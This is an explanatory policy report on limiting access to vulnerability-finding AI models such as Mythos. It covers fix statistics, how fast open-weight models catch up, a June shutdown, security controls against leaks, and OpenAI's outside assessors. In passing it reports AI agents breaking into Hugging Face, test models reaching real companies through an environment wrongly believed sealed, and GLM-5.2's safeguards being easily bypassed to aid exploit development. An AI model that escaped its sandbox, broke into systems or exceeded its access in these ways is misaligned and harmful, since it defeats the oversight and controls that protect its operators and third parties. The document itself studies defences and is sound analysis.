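Mozilla has had the clearest success. In April 2026 it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to a Mozilla post quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's engineers had more practice by the second scan, so the better model may not explain the whole difference. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

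The table sets flaws found against flaws fixed. The Firefox figures are Mozilla's, and all the others are Anthropic's.

| Software | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | At least 271 | 271 |
| Glasswing partners' software, to 22 May | More than 10,000 rated high or critical | Not given |
| Claude Security customers' own code, first three weeks | Not given | More than 2,100 |
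| Anthropic's scan of open-source software, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 of them reported to maintainers | 629 |

The partners' total doesn't show how much safer anyone is, because Anthropic didn't say how many of those flaws the partners had fixed. It did mention signs of faster repair, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

Only the open-source scan allows a proper comparison. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates by 2 November and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 checked findings and 3,225 that the firms had not checked. Maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed.

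On 22 May the same dashboard had listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the reports they already have. This estimate is rough, partly because the May count covered only Mythos Preview's findings and some of the growth comes from adding other models' findings. Some reports are also probably false alarms, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release quietly.

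Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Companies that scan their own code have an easier time. Claude Security customers fixed their 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic thinks this was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. They used Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so a company could fix many flaws without being on the Mythos list.

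Outsiders have found problems in Anthropic's figures. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also cites the developer Daniel Stenberg, who received five Mythos findings about curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

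Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, excluded organisations lose little, since they can buy the other models. The Firefox results suggest that Mythos is better, though they come from a single project.

Excluding an organisation probably harms defenders most when it writes its own software and has engineers free to fix it. Exclusion does much less harm when the organisation would mainly have sent more reports to overworked volunteers.

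### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't cut off a user or keep the filters switched on. Once such a model is as good as Mythos, limiting Mythos to approved users no longer keeps its abilities from anyone.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

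In one test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In the other test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time, so DeepSeek's gap on long attacks was larger than AISI's headline range.

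Nobody was defending the simulated networks. AISI also didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. A more serious limit is that both open models had only caught up with systems from before April 2026. That month Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat them. If open models caught up as quickly as before, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November.

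Newer models have come closer. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed the same simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best two closed models completed it six and seven times. On 41 other tasks, K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

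Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In the company's own unverified tests, it was level with Mythos 5 at identifying flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%), according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note from the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But the commentator Nathan Lambert thinks it has reached Mythos's level.

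They may disagree partly because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common kind of flaw, but no open model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. If open models get good at finding flaws before they get good at exploiting them, excluded defenders will have a partial substitute for the restricted models before attackers have a full one.

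However, attackers can do damage with a weaker model, because they can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, and an attack cost about $1,000 in computing. For the patches in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median wait between fix and release was 19 days, and business software typically takes many weeks or months to repair. A partner that publishes a fix early may therefore put slower organisations at greater risk until they install it.

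### Restrictions of three weeks, six months and two years

A three-week restriction covers at most about a sixth of a lag of four to seven months. Chinese developers keep training their own models during those weeks, so the restriction slows them only if they would otherwise have distilled or stolen the restricted model. It could give that model's developer time to fix a fault in its safeguards, but it gives defenders very little time to get ahead.

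Six months is about as long as open models take to catch up with frontier models. Limiting access to a short list of organisations can do the most good during this period, provided they use the time to make repairs. Excluded defenders also lose the most then, because they have no open model of the same quality to use.

If a restriction on one model lasted two years, attackers would have an open equivalent for the last 17 to 20 months. Excluded defenders could use it too, but they would have lost their head start. A government could instead restrict each new model for a few months and then let more organisations use it.

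A restriction might also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, though less so for Mythos 5.2, which has a public twin. AISI measured the lag using only models on general sale.

The invented yearly breach risk of 0.5% per organisation allows a rough estimate of how long a shorter list delays attackers. Suppose that any breach gives attackers the full ability at once, and that an open equivalent arrives after seven months anyway. On average, leaks then give attackers the ability about 0.5 months early if 50 organisations have access, and about 1.7 months early if 200 do. Cutting the list from 200 to 50 therefore delays attackers by about 1.2 months, so it is worthwhile only if it delays repairs by less than that. With a yearly risk of 2%, it delays attackers by about 2.6 months. Both results overstate the benefit of the short list, because many breaches would give attackers much less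 than the full ability. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview, for example, had query access for about two weeks and no lasting copy.

### The June shutdown as an unplanned test

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 cut off security teams' access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. Approved US institutions lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days and foreign partners lost it for longer, though some partners kept Mythos Preview.

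Security leaders protested in their open letter, but no affected organisation appears to have published a count of the flaws it couldn't look for or the repairs it had to postpone.

Attackers still had other models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI found that those safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop exploits. Defenders could also download GLM-5.2, and the software company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

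Allied governments continued to cooperate with the United States and its developers, at least in public. South Korea's science ministry signed its memorandum with Anthropic five days into the shutdown, and Britain's AISI published the Kimi K3 tests jointly with CAISI on 23 July. Neither example shows whether those governments now trust American models less. They could also turn to Chinese models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that a few closed-model providers shouldn't control advanced cyber-defence tools. The shutdown would have done serious harm if an ally came to depend on a Chinese model for its defence because it feared Washington would switch off the American one, but that would take much longer than 19 days to appear.

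The shutdown can't show how a long exclusion would affect repairs. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were only three days old, so few teams can have come to rely on them, and most could go back to an older model. Many partners also had a backlog of known flaws, which they could have spent weeks fixing without finding any new ones.

Anthropic's ledger is little help in checking whether repairs fell. It covers open-source software, not the partners' own code, and Garrity found that Anthropic had updated it only twice by about September, both times in bulk. The lack of a known disaster during the shutdown is also weak evidence that it did no harm, because an attacker might exploit a flaw in December that a defender would have found in June.

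### The reply from supporters of restriction

Supporters of restriction can accept that open models will catch up and still want to limit access to a few organisations. Repairs take months, so they value every month before attackers get the same ability. At the pace since May, one extra month means about 100 more patches in open-source projects alone. A fix to shared software also reaches many people at once, about 200 million in the case of Firefox. If the first 50 organisations maintain the most widely used software, each of the next 150 probably adds less protection.

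They can also argue that giving more people a tool for finding flaws may only lengthen the queue of unrepaired ones, since maintainers are asking for fewer reports. In its June announcement, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

This reply is persuasive for open-source software but much weaker for code that a company maintains itself, since the Claude Security customers repaired theirs quickly. It also depends on organisations outside the list using the extra months well. One critic of open-weight releases told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. That is a good reason to give the hospital more time, but the hospital will still need someone to install the fixes.

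The evidence on what happens once attackers have a strong open model is mixed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He had based it on GLM-5.3, which by then had been out for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert still largely stands by his claim but is nervous about it. The disclosures may be good news, because they can mean defenders are finding more flaws. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web.

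Better data could settle much of the dispute. The most useful figures on repairs would be dated counts of flaws found, flaws fixed and fixes installed at organisations that got access at different times. The 70 or so companies that the White House kept waiting in April would make a good comparison if most of them joined in June, because their repairs in May would show what they could do without Mythos. Researchers also need to establish when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting flaws, and when criminals start using such a model successfully.

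It would also help to know how often attackers find the same flaws as Mythos. Anthropic's ledger could eventually show this, because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check against the details once Anthropic publishes them. Garrity has already found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people sometimes find the same ones. If attackers often do too, secrecy gives defenders little extra time and faster repairs matter more, which favours wider access. If they rarely do, a leaked list of unpatched flaws would give them far more than they could find alone, which strengthens the case for limiting access to a few organisations.

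## Which controls lower the risk that each added party brings

A developer that wants to admit more organisations without adding to the total risk has to make each one less likely to have a breach. In the simple probability model, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 22% for 50 organisations with a yearly risk of 0.5% each, and also 22% for 100 organisations at 0.25%, so halving the risk per organisation offsets doubling the number of organisations.

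The existing members have to improve too. If the first 50 stay at 0.5% and only the 50 newcomers get down to 0.25%, the chance rises to 31%. But the reduction can come from several controls together. Two controls that each stop 30% of breaches leave about half of them, as long as the second works equally well on the breaches that get past the first. Often it won't, because a thief careful enough to evade the first control may also evade the second.

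No public measurement shows how much any control lowers this risk for access to an AI model. The evidence is mostly recorded incidents, plus reasoning about how each control works.

### Before the first login

Before giving a company access, a developer or government agency can find out who owns it, who appoints its managers and where the rest of its corporate group earns its money. These checks address misuse by a whole organisation, where a parent company or a foreign government orders the staff to hand something over. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls to protect AI developers from the most capable foreign intelligence services. It calls for developers to keep a ranked inventory of their suppliers and to assess them continuously, because a company may change owners after it passes a check.

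Little evidence supports ownership checks. None of the leaks on record came through a company with a suspect owner. SK Telecom lost access over ownership concerns, but nobody has publicly accused it of leaking anything. Officials can also apply the checks unevenly, as they seem to have done when they left SK hynix on the list. Ownership checks don't address the risk from an honest company with poor security.

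The next control is to check each person. Every user gets a personal account, proves their identity and logs in with something a thief can't easily copy, such as the physical security keys that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak users. This addresses false accounts and stolen passwords. The distillation campaigns relied on fraudulent accounts, so they are good evidence for this control. The Danish register case may be another example, if the intruder got in with a weak password, as reported. An identity check can't stop a verified person from sharing access, which the contractor in the Mythos Preview case reportedly did.

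AI agents make this harder. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools its customers' staff use. The median customer with at least one agent had seven. Agents often ran on the login of the employee who had built them, so their activity appeared in the customer's logs as the employee's. A developer may therefore have verified the right person and still not know whether that person or an agent is sending the requests. Nudge Security sells a remedy for this problem, and its customers may not be typical.

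### What each login can reach

Under the principle of least access, a login should reach only what its holder's task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. This limits the damage from leakage, misuse and compromise, because neither a thief nor a dishonest user can get more than the login allows. Excessive permissions were the most common fault in the leaks on record, but the evidence for the closest example, the contractor's login in the Mythos Preview case, comes from press reports.

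Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job at a developer, including those of outside contractors who build its systems, one of five sensitivity levels based on how close the job comes to the weights. Two people, at least one of them from the top level, would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, so a malicious insider would need an accomplice.

Least access tends to be hard to maintain because people change jobs and keep their old permissions. Nudge Security warns that an agent may also keep its access when the employee who built it moves to another role. It can also be hard to say in advance what access a task requires. For example, an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour can't list every file they will need.

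Isolation is a stronger version of the same idea, and it suits contractors. They work in a separate environment with no connection to the internet or to the developer's other systems, so the effects of a mistake or break-in stay within it. A guide from the research organisation RAND recommends dividing networks into segments and restricting which internal services a language model can reach, partly to limit insider threats.

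The tests that reached real companies are the clearest evidence for isolation, since the models could not have got out without a route to the internet. The Mythos Preview case is more ambiguous. Isolation may have protected Anthropic's other systems, but the intruders wanted Mythos, which was in the vendor's environment.

Those failed tests also show that isolation fails when somebody wrongly believes an environment is sealed. Irregular, the firm that built the tests, almost certainly knew the principle, because two of its staff had contributed to the SL5 Standard. The standard calls for regular attempts to get data out of a protected system, and such a test could have found the open route before a model did.

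### Watching and limiting use

A developer can log every prompt and output and check the logs for signs of misuse, distillation or a stolen login. Just Security adds that logging deters misuse and gives a company the records it needs if it chooses to report a violation. The best evidence for monitoring comes from Denmark, where new monitoring caught the second intruder, who had stolen far less than the first.

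Logs are only useful if somebody examines them well. Anthropic had the transcripts of the tests that went wrong, but its first review still missed an incident. Software can read far more than people can, but it also makes mistakes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

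Logging also reduces users' privacy. A security team's prompts can contain its employer's source code and the addresses of internal systems, and the outputs can describe unfixed flaws. When a developer stores these logs for hundreds of partners, they become a much more attractive target than any one partner's laptop. The developer's reviewers can also read the logs, and some developers sell products that compete with their customers'.

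Monitoring can also intrude on employees' privacy. Under the SL5 Standard, it ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to intensive monitoring of the few people who handle weights. In guidance that the standard reproduces, NIST, the US standards agency, warns that searching personnel records for signs of an insider threat could raise significant privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to take part.

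A developer can reduce these drawbacks by using software to flag unusual requests, limiting reviewers to those requests, and deleting the rest after a few weeks. But early deletion destroys evidence that investigators may need later. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth testing incident by reviewing stored transcripts.

Limits on volume require staff to read much less. A developer can cap how many requests a company sends per day, which addresses distillation and bulk copying. It can also cap how much data leaves the machines holding the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce that second cap, so that it still works if every other defence fails. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them out at one megabyte per second, and more than seven months at a tenth of that speed.

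The first Danish theft is strong evidence for a cap on requests, though a cap works less well against someone who spreads requests over many accounts, unless the developer can tell that the accounts are linked. A cap also doesn't protect small secrets, because a write-up of an unpatched flaw may be a few pages long and would pass under any limit that left the model usable. An honest partner that scans millions of lines of code may look much like a distiller, so a tight limit would also slow down the repairs that the programme is meant to speed up.

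### Suppliers, and taking access back

A partner's own suppliers can expose the model even if they don't appear on the developer's list. The usual remedy is a contract requiring the partner to impose the same security duties on its subcontractors, who must impose them on theirs. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers look as far as "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers".

Such clauses probably wouldn't have prevented the breach at Mercor. The attack began with LiteLLM, which is open source, and a company that downloads free code usually has no contract through which to pass a duty on. A supplier that does sign a contract may still change nothing. The developer could inspect its direct suppliers, but probably couldn't inspect those suppliers' own suppliers. There is no public evidence that the clauses reduce leaks, though they may make it easier to assign blame afterwards.

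The last control is withdrawing access quickly. In June, Anthropic shut off a hosted model within about 90 minutes, although it did so by cutting off everyone. Quick withdrawal limits how long a thief or a dishonest user can keep using a model, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and faster withdrawal would have made little difference while Anthropic apparently didn't know about the group.

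A common reason access isn't withdrawn is that people forget they granted it. When an employee clicks "allow" so that an AI tool can read their files or email, the permission normally lasts until somebody revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, according to Markovic, attackers stole permissions of this kind that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies. A developer can avoid relying on anyone's memory by making access expire every few months unless the partner renews it for each named person.

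### When a partner doesn't supervise its staff

Most of these controls depend on the partner doing its share. Anthropic lets the customer choose most users. It might notice an odd pattern of requests, but it can't see an engineer printing a list of unpatched flaws, and it may not hear that the engineer has recently resigned.

A contract can require the partner to keep a list of users, remove people who leave and report any breach. Denmark's register had a similar rule, but the intruder claims to have used a former employee's login. If that is true, the company broke the rule, and nobody had checked whether it was complying.

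Contracts can also discourage partners from reporting small breaches, because a partner that reports a breach may lose its access. A developer could promise that a prompt report will not by itself end a partner's access, and could expel only partners that conceal something. Surprise inspections would also help, but a developer with hundreds of customers could inspect only a few, and some customers would refuse to let a supplier search their systems.

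### The controls and the leaks on record

In this table, "supported" means that published accounts of an incident describe a weakness the control directly addresses. "Conjecture" means that the link between the control and the incident depends on unconfirmed reports or guesses about how people would have behaved.

| Control | Leak where it might have helped | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | None known | Conjecture about future cases |
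| Identity checks on each person | Distillation through false accounts | Supported, by Anthropic's own account |
| Least access | Mythos Preview | Conjecture, from press reports about the contractor's login |
| Isolated environments | Tests that reached real companies | Supported |
| Logging and review | Second Danish theft, which monitoring did limit | Supported |
| Logging and review | Linwei Ding's uploads at Google | Conjecture, because it's unclear what Google's logs showed at the time |
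| Limits on volume | First Danish theft | Supported |
| Duties on suppliers | Mercor | Conjecture |
| Quick withdrawal | First Danish theft, if the login was a former employee's | Conjecture |

The best-supported controls are mostly technical and work regardless of the user's motives or nationality. This is partly because a missing limit or an open route to the internet is easy to identify after an incident, while nobody can observe when an ownership check has kept out a spy.

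### Binding rules and promises

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its duties for general-purpose models were already in force when Latham & Watkins published *EU AI Act* in September 2025. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the Act, according to CSET. A developer that declines to sign the code must still obey the Act.

The code's security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, it covers cyber security, physical security and insider risks, and calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life. Adequacy depends on the developer's Security Goal, which states the attackers it intends to keep out. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection against insiders, prevention of unauthorised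 network access and protection of unreleased weights among the measures. Under the opening principles of *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often have to match at least the state of the art.

These measures seem to protect mainly the developer's own systems and probably do not cover a list of unpatched flaws on a partner's laptop. ALLAI mentions staged access to a model as a way to reduce dangerous use rather than as a security measure.

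The SL5 Standard is much more detailed, but it is voluntary. It is a March 2026 first draft by a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but that doesn't commit either company to anything. The standard is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

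The standard's controls on insiders depend more on their job than on their citizenship. Everyone would fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances. The developer would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level would have to report foreign contacts, those at the fourth would also have to give notice of travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions after leaving the company. The NIST guidance that the standard draws on allows citizenship as one criterion for screening outside contractors. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has limits and that companies may need government help to do it adequately.

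The standard would also ban microphones, cameras and wireless devices from protected areas, a rule that looks more sensible now that a recorder was found in an OpenAI conference room. These areas would have no connection to outside networks. If a developer applied all these rules to Mythos, a bank couldn't query it over the internet, and the bank's engineers would have to travel to a protected site. The standard therefore suits models that a company uses only for its own research much better than models that hundreds of defenders need.

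Britain's AI cyber security code is also voluntary, though the government intends it as the basis for an international standard, according to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how each company will handle more dangerous models, are promises. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether it has complied and can change the terms. The limits that developers place on partners, such as Anthropic's caps on the number of users, have more force because they are conditions of access. But only the developer can enforce them, and it may not do so if it fears losing the customer.

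### OpenAI's four outside assessors

Security controls can also hinder people whose job is to find fault with the developer. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November and linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord.

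Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

The four agreements give the assessors much less than that. The table draws on the description of OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

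| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | Six people for four months, and limits on publishing what employees tell them |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and its monitoring records | One run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
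| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave, with their results | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |

OpenAI also lets Apollo's staff talk freely only to employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

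Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators, also criticise the arrangement. They think it lets the company hide things easily, according to thezvi. They may hold a grudge, but they worked closely with the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team.

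OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and disputes.

Some of these limits improve security. Six people with access to unreleased models and training data could leak far more than a bank's security team with query access, so it makes sense to have the six work on site and to give them only the records their task needs. Withholding the records of a training run from METR's staff, for example, prevents them from leaking those records.

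The limits on conversation are harder to defend as protection against leaks. An assessor who has passed the same checks as an employee and signed the same secrecy agreement adds little risk by talking to one more engineer. Limits on Slack access are easier to justify, because full access would expose product plans and private messages unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let assessors search Slack for particular subjects, but it would have to avoid choosing those subjects itself.

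The same controls can therefore reduce the risk of a leak and increase the risk that a fault goes unnoticed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check would probably require wider access than any of the assessors now has.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material. But Apollo negotiated some protection. OpenAI can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can therefore at least learn if OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff told Apollo.
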